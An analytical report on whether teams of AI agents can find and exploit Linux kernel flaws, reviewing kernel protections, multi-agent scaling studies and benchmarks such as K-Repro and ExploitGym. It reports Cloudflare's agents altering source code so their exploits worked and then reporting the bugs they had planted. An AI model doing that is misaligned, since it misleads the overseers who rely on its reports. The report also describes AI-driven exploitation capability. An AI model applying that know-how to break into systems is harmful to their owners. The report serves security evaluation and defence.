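# Could cooperating AI agents break into operating-system kernels?

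## What a kernel protects and what the threat claims

The kernel is the core of an operating system such as Linux, Windows or macOS. It decides which program runs next, how much memory each program may use, and who may read which file. It also controls hardware, from disks to network cards, through code called device drivers. Because the kernel has full control of the machine, an attacker who takes it over does too. Breaking into a kernel has long been work for specialists. Researchers and AI companies are now asking whether AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, can also do it, and whether several agents working together can do it better than one.

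Linux is the usual test case. Anybody can read its source code, and it runs in Android phones, cloud data centres and supercomputers. Of its more than 40 million lines, agents at the AI company OpenAI picked out about 7% as both relevant to security and reachable by low-privileged users, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

### How the processor keeps programs out

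The processor separates the kernel from other software by running code in at least two modes. Browsers, games and office programs run in a restricted mode, where they cannot use some instructions or access some memory. Only kernel code should run unrestricted. If an ordinary program tries to write to the kernel's memory, the processor blocks the attempt.

A program that needs to open a file or send data over the network therefore has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. The program specifies the service and executes a special instruction, which switches the processor to the unrestricted mode and makes it jump to an entry point that the kernel set up in advance, so the program cannot choose where in the kernel it arrives. Kernel code checks whether the user is allowed what the program requested, does the work or returns an error, and switches the processor back. There are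 several hundred system calls, and a mistake in the code behind any of them may let a program do more than the check allows.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, a documentation page written by the Linux developers in May 2026, describes what the kernel is supposed to guarantee. By default, users can keep their files, memory and running programs private from one another. A user without special permissions, which Linux calls capabilities, cannot change the kernel's memory or settings or bring the machine down. The root account has full administrative rights, so nothing root does on its own machine counts as a break-in. An ordinary user becoming root without permission does count, and is called local privilege escalation.

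Root is an account and the kernel is a program, but on an ordinary system someone with root access is close to controlling the kernel, because root can usually load new code into it. *Kernel Self-Protection*, another page of the Linux kernel documentation, therefore treats defence against root as a more demanding goal than defence against ordinary users.

Most other protections on the machine depend on the kernel as well. Containers isolate groups of programs from one another, access policies limit what each program may use, and filters limit which system calls it may make. The kernel enforces all of them, so a successful attack on the kernel makes them useless, as Cook explained in *Linux Kernel Self-Protection* (2017). For example, an access policy might confine a web server to its own folder. The policy is stored in kernel memory, so an attacker who can write to kernel memory can change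 it.

*SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 140 research efforts and systems for handling kernel bugs, gives a further reason, which is that the parts of a kernel are not isolated from one another. When a browser crashes, the operating system cleans up and other programs carry on. A single kernel bug, however, can corrupt any part of the system's state, sometimes without a visible symptom. That includes bugs in device drivers, which make up most kernel code.

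### Flaws, exploits and protections

A flaw is a mistake in the code. It is a vulnerability if somebody can use it to cross a boundary that the kernel guarantees, and an exploit is a program that does so. Turning a flaw into an exploit can be hard. Many flaws only crash the machine, and a program that causes the crash proves that the flaw exists, but not that it can be exploited. A flaw that looks harmless can also be serious. Bai and colleagues studied 6,946 fixed bugs from syzbot, Google's automatic tester for the Linux kernel. About a quarter of the reports had a harmless-looking symptom, such as a warning or a stall, and in 10.8% of those the fix changed code that matters for memory safety.

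All this makes counts of flaws hard to interpret. Publicly listed vulnerabilities carry a CVE number, and since February 2024 the Linux project has assigned its own, under the rule that "anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result" should have one. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, analysed 6,464 such entries. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, sorted 481 entries from a little over three weeks by practical importance and judged that none called for an emergency patch on machines in general, though a few were urgent for particular set-ups, such as hosts that run untrusted virtual machines under one AMD technology. According to a patch titled *Documentation*, on the Linux kernel mailing list, most bugs reported through the security team are also ordinary ones. A large number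 of "kernel flaws" from an AI system may therefore mean a great deal or rather little, depending on who checked them and against which boundary.

Definitions of zero-day vary. NIST's *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, covers only previously unknown flaws. VITA's *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's IT agency, also covers flaws with no available security fix. The broader definition suits kernels better, because a defender without a fix is exposed whether or not the flaw is known. In this report, a zero-day is therefore a flaw with no public fix. Once a fix is public, the flaw becomes an n-day, which is still dangerous on every machine where the fix has not been installed. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* puts this change earlier, when the flaw itself becomes public. The distinction between zero-days and n-days matters greatly when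 judging agents, because a published fix shows where the flaw was.

The kernel always contains zero-days. Przymus and colleagues estimate a median of 1,976 days (about 5.4 years) between the change that introduced a flaw and its fix in a given long-term version of Linux, although they can date the introductions only approximately. In 2017, Cook gave an average of five years.

Most kernel flaws are memory errors, races or logic errors, though these types overlap. Memory errors are the most common. The kernel is written mainly in C, which leaves the programmer to keep track of memory, and a mistake can make code write past the end of its space or keep using memory it has already released. Races happen because the kernel runs on all the processor's cores at once, so two operations that are each correct alone can go wrong when they touch the same data at the same moment. In a logic error, the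 code runs as written, but the programmer got a rule wrong or left out a check.

*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ranks the types of weakness among the kernel CVEs of June 2026 by frequency. Of the top ten, seven concern memory, two concern locking and races, and one is a built-in check that an attacker can cause to fail. Logic errors barely appear in that list, perhaps because they are spread across many less common types.

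Some families of bugs are harder to work on than others. Among the bugs that Bai and colleagues examined, 44.7% of those involving simultaneous operations came without a program that reproduces them, against 22.4% of the rest. An agent looking for a race may run the right test and see nothing because the timing was wrong on that run. Logic errors can be hard to find because the crash may occur far from the mistake. In one case from the same survey, the kernel crashed while reading the options for attaching a disk, but the mistake was two subsystems away, in the layer that runs security modules, where two modules followed different rules about what a return value meant. To find such an error, a person or an agent has to consider both parts of the code together.

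A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Three kinds come up again and again:

- Address randomisation places the kernel at a different position in memory at each start, so that an attacker does not know where anything is.
- Control-flow checks guard the order in which code runs. One of them puts a secret value next to the record of where a function should return to, and stops if the value has changed. Another, the shadow stack, keeps a second copy of that record.
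- Access policies, of which SELinux is the best known on Linux, lay down which programs may use which files and services, over and above the rights of the user who runs them.

Cook classifies mitigations by whether they depend on a secret. Address randomisation does, so a second flaw that leaks a memory address can defeat it. Read-only memory needs no secret, because the processor blocks every attempt to write there, however much the attacker knows. Mitigations that rely on secrets are still useful because an attacker who guesses wrong risks crashing the machine, which administrators notice. That risk doesn't matter in a laboratory, where an agent can crash and restart its test machine a thousand times.

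A kernel's attack surface is the part of it that a given user or program can reach. Sandboxes, which limit what a program can do, often work by shrinking this surface. On Linux, a program can use a filter called seccomp to give up system calls it does not need, which puts the flaws behind those calls out of its reach, including flaws nobody has found yet. Other features enlarge the surface. Linux can let ordinary users create a private environment, called a user namespace, in which they hold all capabilities, subject to some restrictions. This gives them access to kernel code that only administrators could otherwise reach. The same flaw can therefore be reachable on one machine but not on another running the same kernel version. An exploit that works in a test is evidence mainly about the configuration tested.

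### Most kernel flaws need a way onto the machine

People describe the kernel as protected from outside access, where "outside" mostly means the ordinary programs on the same machine and the users who run them, rather than the internet. The typical kernel flaw is local, so it helps an attacker who can already run programs under a limited account, but not a remote attacker without that access.

A kernel CVE may come with a standard severity score, part of which records where the attacker has to be. Przymus and colleagues examined six long-term versions of Linux, and in each, about 97% or more of the scored flaws were local and about 3% or fewer were open to attack over a network. One sentence in their text gives the network as the usual route, but their counts and the most common scoring pattern in their data both indicate local attacks. The figures are rough, because only 58% of the entries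 had a score and the outside databases that assign the scores seem to follow a template, which could hide some flaws that a patient attacker might reach from further away. Still, the template would have to be wrong very often for local flaws not to be the large majority of those scored.

An attacker needs limited access to a system, called a foothold, to exploit a local flaw. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) explains that local privilege escalation helps someone who already has a limited account, but does not by itself let anyone in from the internet. Attackers get footholds through stolen passwords, flaws in web applications or malicious phone apps, and on a shared server they may rent an account. An AI agent whose operator lets it run commands on a server already has a foothold, so local flaws are the relevant ones and the low share of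 remote flaws is little reassurance.

Some kernel flaws are remote, meaning that an attacker can trigger them over a network without an account. They exist because some kernel code has to handle data from strangers before anybody has logged in. One example of such code is ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, which the security researcher Sean Heelan audited for *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. A remote flaw can be very serious, but only for owners whose machines run the affected code and expose it to a network.

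### Agents, alone and together

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that runs on a language model and repeatedly reasons, plans and acts, adapting to the results. In a simplified form of the paper's notation, the agent at step *t* has a history *h*(*t*) of its actions and observations. The model chooses an action from that history, *a*(*t*) = π(*h*(*t*)), such as a search through source code or a command on a test machine. The environment returns an observation, *o*(*t*) = *E*(*a*(*t*)), and both the action and the observation are added to the history for the next step. *E* is the important part for kernel work, because an agent with a test machine can run a program and see whether the kernel crashes, while a model without tools can only argue that code looks wrong.

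By the same definition, a model that criticises and revises its own work is still one agent, because all the reasoning happens in a single loop. Cooperation needs at least two loops, and cooperating agents can be arranged in three ways.

In the loosest arrangement, copies of an agent work on the problem without contact, and a person or a program pools their results at the end. In a pipeline, each agent has a role and passes its output to the next. One reads code for suspicious places, another tries to reproduce what the first reported, and a third works on the exploit. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this as the sequential structure. In a network, agents exchange messages while they work. They do so either directly, which Kim and colleagues call decentralised, or through a store that all of them can read, which *InconLens* (2026) lists as a shared message pool.

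Many systems add a coordinating agent that divides the job and assigns the pieces. If the workers never see one another's findings, they are still independent copies, even with a coordinator. Whether independent copies "cooperate" is partly a matter of definition, but they belong in the comparison because they are the simplest way to use many agents, and any more elaborate arrangement should outperform them.

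### Five claims inside one threat

Statements of the threat tend to run several things together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), for example, presents teams of agents that share context by messages, exploit previously unknown flaws, and start work when somebody sends one instruction in ordinary language from a distance. That covers discovery, exploitation, cooperation and remoteness in a couple of sentences, and "remotely" there seems to describe the person who gives the order, which is a different matter from a flaw that an attacker can reach over a network. Applied to kernels, the threat consists of five claims, each of which could be true while others are false:

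1. Agents can find flaws in kernels.
2. Agents can turn kernel flaws into working exploits despite the mitigations.
3. Cooperation adds something to what one agent can do.
4. Agents can get to the kernel from outside the machine.
5. All this happens outside laboratories.

A test of whether agents can find kernel flaws has to start from code whose flaws they do not know and end with someone confirming the results. A list of suspicious places is not enough, given how many human reports already turn out to be ordinary bugs. Exploiting a flaw is a separate ability, which researchers can test by giving an agent a known flaw and asking only for the exploit. An agent might do this well and still be poor at discovery, or the reverse. Strong evidence of this ability would be a program that gains root or kernel control on a machine with its normal protections switched on. Success against a kernel with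 the mitigations turned off is much weaker evidence. Bypassing a single mitigation is also much weaker evidence, because the Linux developers class a bypass with no demonstrable route to an exploit as a weakness, not a vulnerability.

If ten agents find more vulnerabilities than one, the reason may be only that they used ten times the computing. A fair test of cooperation gives the single agent the same model, tools and total budget as the group. Without that control, a group's success is evidence that agents can do the task, but it doesn't show whether the group was necessary.

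An attack from outside usually takes two steps. If agents gain a foothold with probability *f*, and go from a foothold to root with probability *e*, they manage both with probability *f* × *e*. To use invented numbers, agents that gain a foothold in 10% of attempts and turn 90% of footholds into root would succeed 9% of the time. A high score on local exploits is therefore weak evidence about attacks from the internet until somebody has measured *f*. A remote kernel flaw would let agents skip the foothold, so such flaws deserve separate attention even though they are a small share of kernel flaws.

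The claim about the world outside laboratories depends less on the other claims than one might expect. Real attackers do not need agents that can discover new vulnerabilities, because many machines run old kernels that can be attacked with an n-day. But a real target may also have monitoring, an unfamiliar configuration and an administrator who notices an unexpected restart. An experimenter can record every step an agent takes, whereas someone investigating a break-in has to work from what the attacker left behind, and traces of a kernel exploit do not by themselves show whether a person or a model wrote it.

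## What cooperation between agents could add

The usual argument for using several agents starts with the size of the code. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and everything an agent has read and tried has to fit inside it. When the window fills up, the software around the agent typically summarizes the history, which can lose earlier findings. The internet company Cloudflare had this problem when it searched more than fifty of its own code repositories with Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), one session usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of a 100,000-line repository. The 7% of Linux that OpenAI's agents picked out is about 2.8 million lines, 28 times the size of that repository.

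Several agents can split up the code or divide the work by role, which gives each agent a narrower question. Cloudflare reports that models reasoned better when it asked separately whether some code had a bug and whether an attacker could reach that bug from outside. Agents can also work at the same time. A lone agent usually pursues one hypothesis at a time, whereas Cloudflare had about fifty agents searching at once.

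Agents can also check one another's work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models correct errors in their own answers with how well they correct the same errors when they come from outside. This gap, or "blind spot", averaged 64.5% and was still 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may do better. But if the pattern holds, an agent is a poor judge of its own work, and even a fresh copy of the same model might judge it better, because the copy would receive the work as outside input.

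A lone agent can get some of these benefits by keeping notes in a file, clearing its context and moving on to the next part of the code. Its operator can also open a new session to review the result. The main advantages of a group over an agent working this way are speed and the chance to share findings during the work.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an agent succeeds in a single attempt with probability *p*, and that attempts are independent, so one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.05 and *n* = 50, that is about 92%. The agent would probably look harmless in a single test, even though at least one of 50 copies would usually succeed.

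That result depends on every target being equally hard. Suppose instead that half the targets are impossible for this agent and the other half have *p* = 0.10. The average is still 0.05, and a single attempt does equally well in both cases, but repetition helps far less:

| Attempts | Every target has *p* = 0.05 | Half impossible, half *p* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% |
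| 50 | 92% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The same holds for any mixture of easy and hard targets. Because (1−*p*)^*n* is a convex function of *p*, variation in *p* around the same average lowers the chance of success when there are two or more attempts. A success rate averaged over many targets can therefore overstate how much repetition helps.

This matters more to an attacker who has to break into one particular machine than to one who can use any flaw. With ten targets drawn from the same mixture and fifty attempts at each, the second attacker has about a 99.9% chance of at least one success.

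*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested a system called K-Repro on 100 known Linux kernel flaws. Given the published fix for each flaw, the system had to write a program that triggers the flaw, which falls short of an exploit. With the stronger of two model settings, K-Repro succeeded on 56 flaws in its first run and 52 in its second. At least one of the two runs succeeded on 63 flaws, compared with about 79 expected if the runs had been independent and all flaws equally hard. A third run on the remaining flaws added one more, and further runs added none. The first run therefore accounted for 56 of the 64 flaws K-Repro ever triggered, and repeated attempts on the other 36 all failed.

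The formula also depends on someone being able to tell which attempt worked. This is fairly easy with a kernel exploit, because a program either gains root on the test machine or doesn't. A list of suspected flaws is harder to judge. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) examined agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. No configuration reported all the known vulnerabilities in a single run, and pooling three runs substantially raised the share found. But false positives also accumulated, and according to the paper, repeated testing may be impractical for some configurations.

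The calculation is different for a pipeline, because every stage has to work. If an attack has four stages and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 0.8^4, or 41%, of the time. A second independent try at each stage raises the stage's success rate to 1−0.2², or 96%, and the chain's to 85%. Running the entire chain twice also allows up to eight stage attempts, but raises the chain's success rate to only 65%. Retrying each stage does better because a failure means repeating one stage instead of the whole chain.

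However, the system can retry a stage only if it detects that the stage failed. Suppose a checker catches half of all failures and never rejects good work. Each stage then succeeds 88% of the time, and the whole chain 60%. If the checker catches no failures, the chain's success rate falls back to 41%. The reliability of a pipeline for kernel work therefore depends on the tests between its stages, and some stages are easier to test than others. A test can easily detect a crash, but it may miss a wrong explanation of why the kernel crashed, which then passes to the next agent.

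None of this arithmetic requires more than one agent. A single agent could make fifty attempts in sequence, or retry each stage itself, but it would take longer. If each attempt takes an hour, fifty agents working in parallel need an hour and a single agent needs about two days. That difference may matter when an attacker is trying to exploit an n-day before administrators install the fix.

### Copies share blind spots

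Independence is a strong assumption for copies of one model. They have the same training and tend to do badly on the same problems, so if one copy misses a type of flaw, the other 49 may miss it too. Random variation between runs helps only on problems the model sometimes gets right.

Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy, because their errors overlap too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar errors, after correcting for the agreement that high accuracy produces by itself. If that trend continues, mixing models will provide less variety as the models improve.

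*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging *n* equally noisy estimates whose errors have correlation *r* leaves (1+(*n*−1)*r*)/*n* of the variance of a single estimate. For three estimates with *r* = 0.77, that is 85%, about the same as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts.

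Mixing models probably helps a search for flaws more than the forecasting result suggests. Forecasting is very different from examining kernel code, and the forecasting result came from older models. A search also needs only one model to succeed, whereas every wrong forecast makes an average less accurate. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that each model found a different share of the bugs in the same target.

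Shared blind spots are a bigger problem for checking, because a checker with the same mistaken belief as the agent that wrote a report will approve it. The results on self-correction suggest that a fresh copy can catch slips the first agent missed in its own work, but they give less reason to expect the copy to catch a misunderstanding that comes from their shared training.

### What gets lost between agents

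Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument against teams. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages that team members pass on. If the team derives *M* from *C*, then by the data processing inequality, *M* cannot carry more information about *Y* than *C* does (*I*(*Y*;*C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*M*)). The best possible predictor working from *C* also makes no more errors than the best one working from *M*, because a single agent could always write the team's messages itself and then decide as the team would.

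The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook things in long or noisy contexts, and Tran and Kiela predict that a well-designed team can then match or occasionally outperform a single agent. A kernel is far too large for one context, so these conditions may well be normal in kernel work. The argument also assumes that the team starts with the same information as the single agent. Agents that read different files and run their own tests collect information that no single context contains, although a lone agent with enough time could gather it too.

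Communication between agents also creates practical problems. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey and comparison of systems for automated penetration testing, reports that frequent communication tends to lose information and that a summarising agent can make the loss worse. In a pipeline with a fixed order, errors accumulate unless something monitors the steps and allows the system to return to an earlier one. Letting a coordinating agent choose the next step makes the system more flexible, but a coordinator acting on a false belief can send the whole group down a dead end.

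In a network where every agent can message every other, *n* agents form *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, so two agents make one pair, four make six, and fifty make 1,225. *CooperBench* (2026) tested cooperation on programming tasks by comparing two agents that each built one of two features with one agent that built both. The pair did worse with every model. In a small follow-up on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Coordination is still possible, since agents have organised themselves in at least one real incident.

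### The University of Illinois study

The best-known evidence for teams of attacking agents comes from the University of Illinois. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2024) tested a system called HPTSA on 14 flaws in open-source web software. A planning agent explores the website and decides what to attempt. A manager then chooses among six specialist agents, most of which concentrate on one type of web flaw. After seeing earlier results, the manager can send a specialist out again with better instructions. The specialists report to the manager and do not exchange messages with each other.

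All 14 flaws already had CVE numbers. They counted as zero-days because they were published after GPT-4's training data ended and the agents received no description of them. Every flaw was at least medium severity, and the researchers had reproduced each one by hand. They ran the attacks in a sandbox and read the agents' records to confirm each success.

The main comparison was with a single GPT-4 agent from the group's earlier work. That agent served as an upper bound when it was given a description of the flaw and as a lower bound when it wasn't. The other baselines were the general-purpose multi-agent system MetaGPT and two conventional security tools, ZAP and Metasploit.

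HPTSA succeeded in 18% of individual runs and exploited 42% of the flaws at least once in five tries. Its success rate was 4.3 times that of the single agent without a description on individual runs, and 2.0 times over five tries. The single agent with a description did up to 1.8 times better than HPTSA over five tries. MetaGPT, which also uses several agents, exploited nothing, so having several agents was not enough by itself. The conventional tools also exploited nothing, as did HPTSA when either of two open-weight models replaced GPT-4.

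These percentages are based on only 14 flaws. A rate of 42% is about six flaws and half that rate is about three, so the team and the lone agent differ by about three flaws over five tries. The researchers also tried OpenAI's o3, a newer reasoning model, which reached 36%, or about five flaws. They attribute its slightly weaker result to copying commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the website, which it did in 30% of attempts.

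If each run independently had an 18% chance of exploiting any given flaw, five runs would exploit about 63% of the flaws. HPTSA exploited only 42% in five runs, probably because some flaws were beyond its ability. One of these depended on a web address that appeared nowhere on the site, and none of the agents found it.

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of the team one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing the specialists with a single generic agent halved success over five tries, and taking away the reference documents cut it by 20%. Keeping the specialists but removing the hierarchy, so that they were called at random, cut it to a sixth. In this system, directing the attempts seems to have mattered as well as making many of them.

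The study has no control in which a lone agent gets the same total budget as the team. In one case the paper describes, a single run of HPTSA included nine runs by specialists, three for each of three types of flaw, so a team run involves much more than one ordinary attempt. But HPTSA cost only about a quarter more per run than the earlier agent given a description of the flaw ($4.39 against $3.52). Extra spending alone may not explain a fourfold difference, but without a matched comparison, the effect of teamwork can't be separated from the effects of retries, documents and specialist instructions.

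The study also has limited relevance to kernels. An agent can visit a website's pages and try a fairly small set of common flaw types on each one, but an agent working on a kernel has to reason about memory and timing in millions of lines of code. Web flaws can let an attacker into a machine, so the study is more relevant to attacks from outside than to what happens after the attacker gets in.

### Teams and single agents with equal budgets

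Simply comparing a team with one agent mixes two effects that *PACE* (2026) distinguishes. Several agents produce several samples, which evens out bad luck, and they also communicate. A fairer baseline for a team of five is the majority vote among the five answers its members gave before they communicated. Any gain over that baseline should come from the communication.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including a sequential pipeline and a debate, while controlling how many tokens (units of text) each system could use for reasoning. They tested four models from three families on questions that require combining several facts. At every token limit except the smallest, where the models hardly reasoned, the single agent was best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 38.0%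 for the debate and 37.6% for the pipeline. These differences are small, so the result is mainly evidence against the idea that dividing up the reasoning improves it.

*At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) held the number of model calls constant and also found no advantage for a team. A team given two to three times as much computing only tied with the single agent, at 73.9% each.

In the broadest test, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team arrangements in 260 configurations. The single agent and each team had the same maximum number of iterations, so the single agent got more rounds of reasoning than each team member. Averaged over all tasks, teams changed performance by −0.3%, but the results varied widely. The table shows the change relative to the single agent for the worst and best team arrangement on each task.

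| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web browsing | −35% | +9% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Software engineering | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide between agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another reads the news. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps, each dependent on the last, so splitting the work only adds messages between agents. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is a rough guide, since the statistical model behind it explained only about 37% of the variation in held-out configurations.

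This pattern suggests that cooperation would help more in searching a kernel for flaws than in writing one exploit. Agents can examine different subsystems with little communication, whereas the steps of an exploit usually depend on one another. Even the best team brought almost no benefit on software engineering and command-line tasks, the tested tasks closest to kernel work, but Kim and colleagues used only 20 of each. Their test of independent copies also doesn't show how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success, because the system joined the copies' outputs without comparing them. In kernel work, running the attempts on a test machine can often show which one succeeded.

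Teams of agents sometimes find more than a single agent when they use more tokens. In *The More the Better?* (2026), a team reviewing financial documents used 2.2 to 2.4 times as many tokens as a single agent. With the three weaker models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the hidden defects, though the gain was statistically clear for only two of those models. The team also raised more false alarms with every model. Sonnet 5.5, the strongest model, caught every defect as a single agent, but as a team it missed two and added 15 false alarms.

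Security exercises can show much larger gains. *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) used capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks a deliberately weak program to obtain hidden text. With GPT-5, the team's success rate was 40 percentage points higher than the single agent's on tasks that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. On one memory-corruption task, it rose from 20% to 80%, which the paper attributes to a validator whose negative feedback led the team to replace stalled plans. This is the strongest result here in favour of giving agents separate roles for work that resembles kernel exploitation. However, the exercises are far smaller than a kernel, and unless the team and the single agent had the same budget, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the roles.

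None of these comparisons involves kernels, and no published test appears to compare a team with a single agent on kernel flaws using the same model, tools and budget. Teams such as OpenAI's pipeline of roles and a group of agents that examined Linux file sharing have found kernel flaws, but not in such a test.

### Cloudflare's case for orchestration

People who run large searches often judge teams of agents more favourably than researchers running controlled studies do. Cloudflare first used one long set of instructions to guide an agent, with some help from subagents, through a security audit in a single session. By its coverage measurements, one run found about half the bugs that several runs would find together, and the bugs it missed tended to be subtler. Repetition helped more here than in K-Repro, perhaps because an open-ended search has more places to look than an attempt to reproduce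 a known flaw. Cloudflare's sessions also ran out of context after about an hour, and a crash meant starting again.

Cloudflare replaced the single session with a harness, which is software that gives each agent a narrow question and stores the findings in a database instead of one agent's context. A separate agent tries to disprove each finding and cannot report any of its own. A different model then reviews the findings that were not disproved. Cloudflare considers this separation essential because its searching agents sometimes edited the source code to make their exploits work, then reported the bugs they had created.

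This system is close to a set of independent workers with a shared store and an outside check. The agents have little free conversation with each other, so the system avoids much of the coordination trouble that *CooperBench* measured. The remaining coordination still takes effort. Cloudflare's review system held 13,841 findings from 145 repositories in June 2026, and comparing every pair would take about 96 million comparisons. Ordinary code therefore makes a short list of likely duplicates before an agent looks at them.

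Cloudflare's account is useful evidence because it comes from months of work on real code. But the company did not run a controlled comparison with equal budgets. It worked on its own software and the open-source projects it depends on, so its figures may not apply to kernels. It does not claim to know how many bugs the system misses, since nobody has a complete list of them. Cloudflare also sells security products, and its first post ends by connecting its lessons to them.

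The same post contains evidence that a better model can matter more than a better arrangement of agents. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the harness it used for Mythos Preview, they found a fair number of the same bugs and sometimes reasoned about them well. Mythos Preview could combine several small flaws into a working attack, but the other models tended to stop before that step. Since the harness was the same, that difference came from the model.

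## Controlled experiments on known kernel flaws

An agent reproduces a flaw when it writes a program that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the kernel. Exploiting the flaw is much harder, because a crash stops the whole machine, including the attacker's own program, whereas an exploit has to keep the kernel running, get past the mitigations and leave the attacker in control. Google's kernelCTF programme pays for working exploits against Linux kernels it has set up, and some of the exploits that researchers and agents have written for it still needed human help.

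Researchers usually test both abilities on flaws that already have a fix, because they then know what the agent should achieve and can give every model the same task. These tests leave out most of the work of finding a flaw. The agent also gets the kernel's source code and a test machine. Someone attacking Linux can get these too, by downloading the source code and building a private copy of the target. But they have to know which version and settings the real target uses, and may get only one try at it.

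### From a published fix to a crash

The K-Repro study, *Patch-to-PoC*, tested only whether an agent could reproduce flaws. Its 100 flaws came from kernelCTF, so someone had already exploited each one and the agent could not fail merely because a flaw was harmless. The agent could read the source code, restart a virtual machine and inspect the running kernel with a debugger, but not search the internet. The study mainly used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

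In the first run, which reproduced 56 flaws, an attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4.02 on average, including failed attempts. All the successes came within 34 minutes, although the agent had up to ten hours for each flaw.

The conventional alternative is directed fuzzing, in which software generates many inputs and steers them towards the code that the fix changed. SyzDirect, the leading directed fuzzer for Linux, reproduced 42 of 100 flaws in its developers' own tests and needed nearly 12 hours per success. The researchers tested K-Repro on the 85 of those flaws whose kernels they could rebuild. It reproduced 57 and needed 17 minutes per success. The 15 missing flaws may have been harder than average, so the success rates aren't fully comparable, but their absence can hardly explain such a large difference in time.

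Many kernelCTF exploits are public, and the model could have remembered some of them from its training. To check this, the researchers compared flaws fixed before the model's training data ended with flaws fixed later. The agent reproduced 34 of the 58 earlier fixes' flaws (59%) and 22 of the 42 later ones (52%), a difference small enough to be chance.

Timing was a bigger obstacle, as the agent reproduced only 7 of the 24 flaws that involve a race, compared with 49 of the other 76. Among flaws without a race, it reproduced 13 of the 15 in which code read or wrote past the end of its memory, and 36 of the 60 in which code used or released memory it had already released. The second kind depends on the order of events in different parts of the kernel, so the agent has more to keep track of.

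The agent seems to have failed most often because it misunderstood the flaw. The researchers studied 13 flaws that the agent never reproduced in any setting. It misunderstood the cause of eight, and it could not get the timing right for two race conditions. The other three attempts failed because of the test environment. In one of the eight, the agent tried to corrupt the type of kernel object that the fix concerned, but the corruption actually happened in a related object that the fix never mentioned.

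Other results in the study also suggest that understanding was the bottleneck. Removing the debugger lowered the success rate by one percentage point, while removing the developers' written explanation of the fix, but not the changed code, lowered it from 56% to 39%.

The researchers recommend more varied hypotheses, which a second agent might supply. But copies of the model may share the same wrong idea, which would explain why repeated runs stalled at 64 flaws.

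### From a crash to an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether agents can turn a known crash into an exploit. The benchmark has 898 cases based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each case, the agent gets the source code, a short description of the flaw, a program that triggers it and a running target. By default, the agent does not get the fix.

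The agent must show that it has broken in by reading a secret, which the researchers generate anew for each target. In the kernel cases, the agent's program runs inside a sandbox on a virtual machine. The secret is on a disk that even root inside the sandbox cannot open, so the agent has to break into the kernel itself.

In the main test, each agent had one two-hour attempt per case, with two kernel defences switched off. These were address randomisation and a ban on user namespaces for ordinary users. Wang and colleagues then switched both on and repeated the cases that the agents had solved.

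| Model | Kernel cases solved, defences off (of 193) | Still solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved only 11% of the kernel cases with the defences off. Mythos Preview solved the most cases overall, 157 against 120 for GPT-5.5, but it solved only 6% of the kernel cases, compared with about 21% for both ordinary programs and V8. Wang and colleagues give several reasons why kernels are harder. Everything running on the machine shares the kernel's memory, which makes its layout hard to predict. Many flaws depend on race conditions, an exploit for one version may fail on the next, and a crashed kernel leaves little information about what went wrong.

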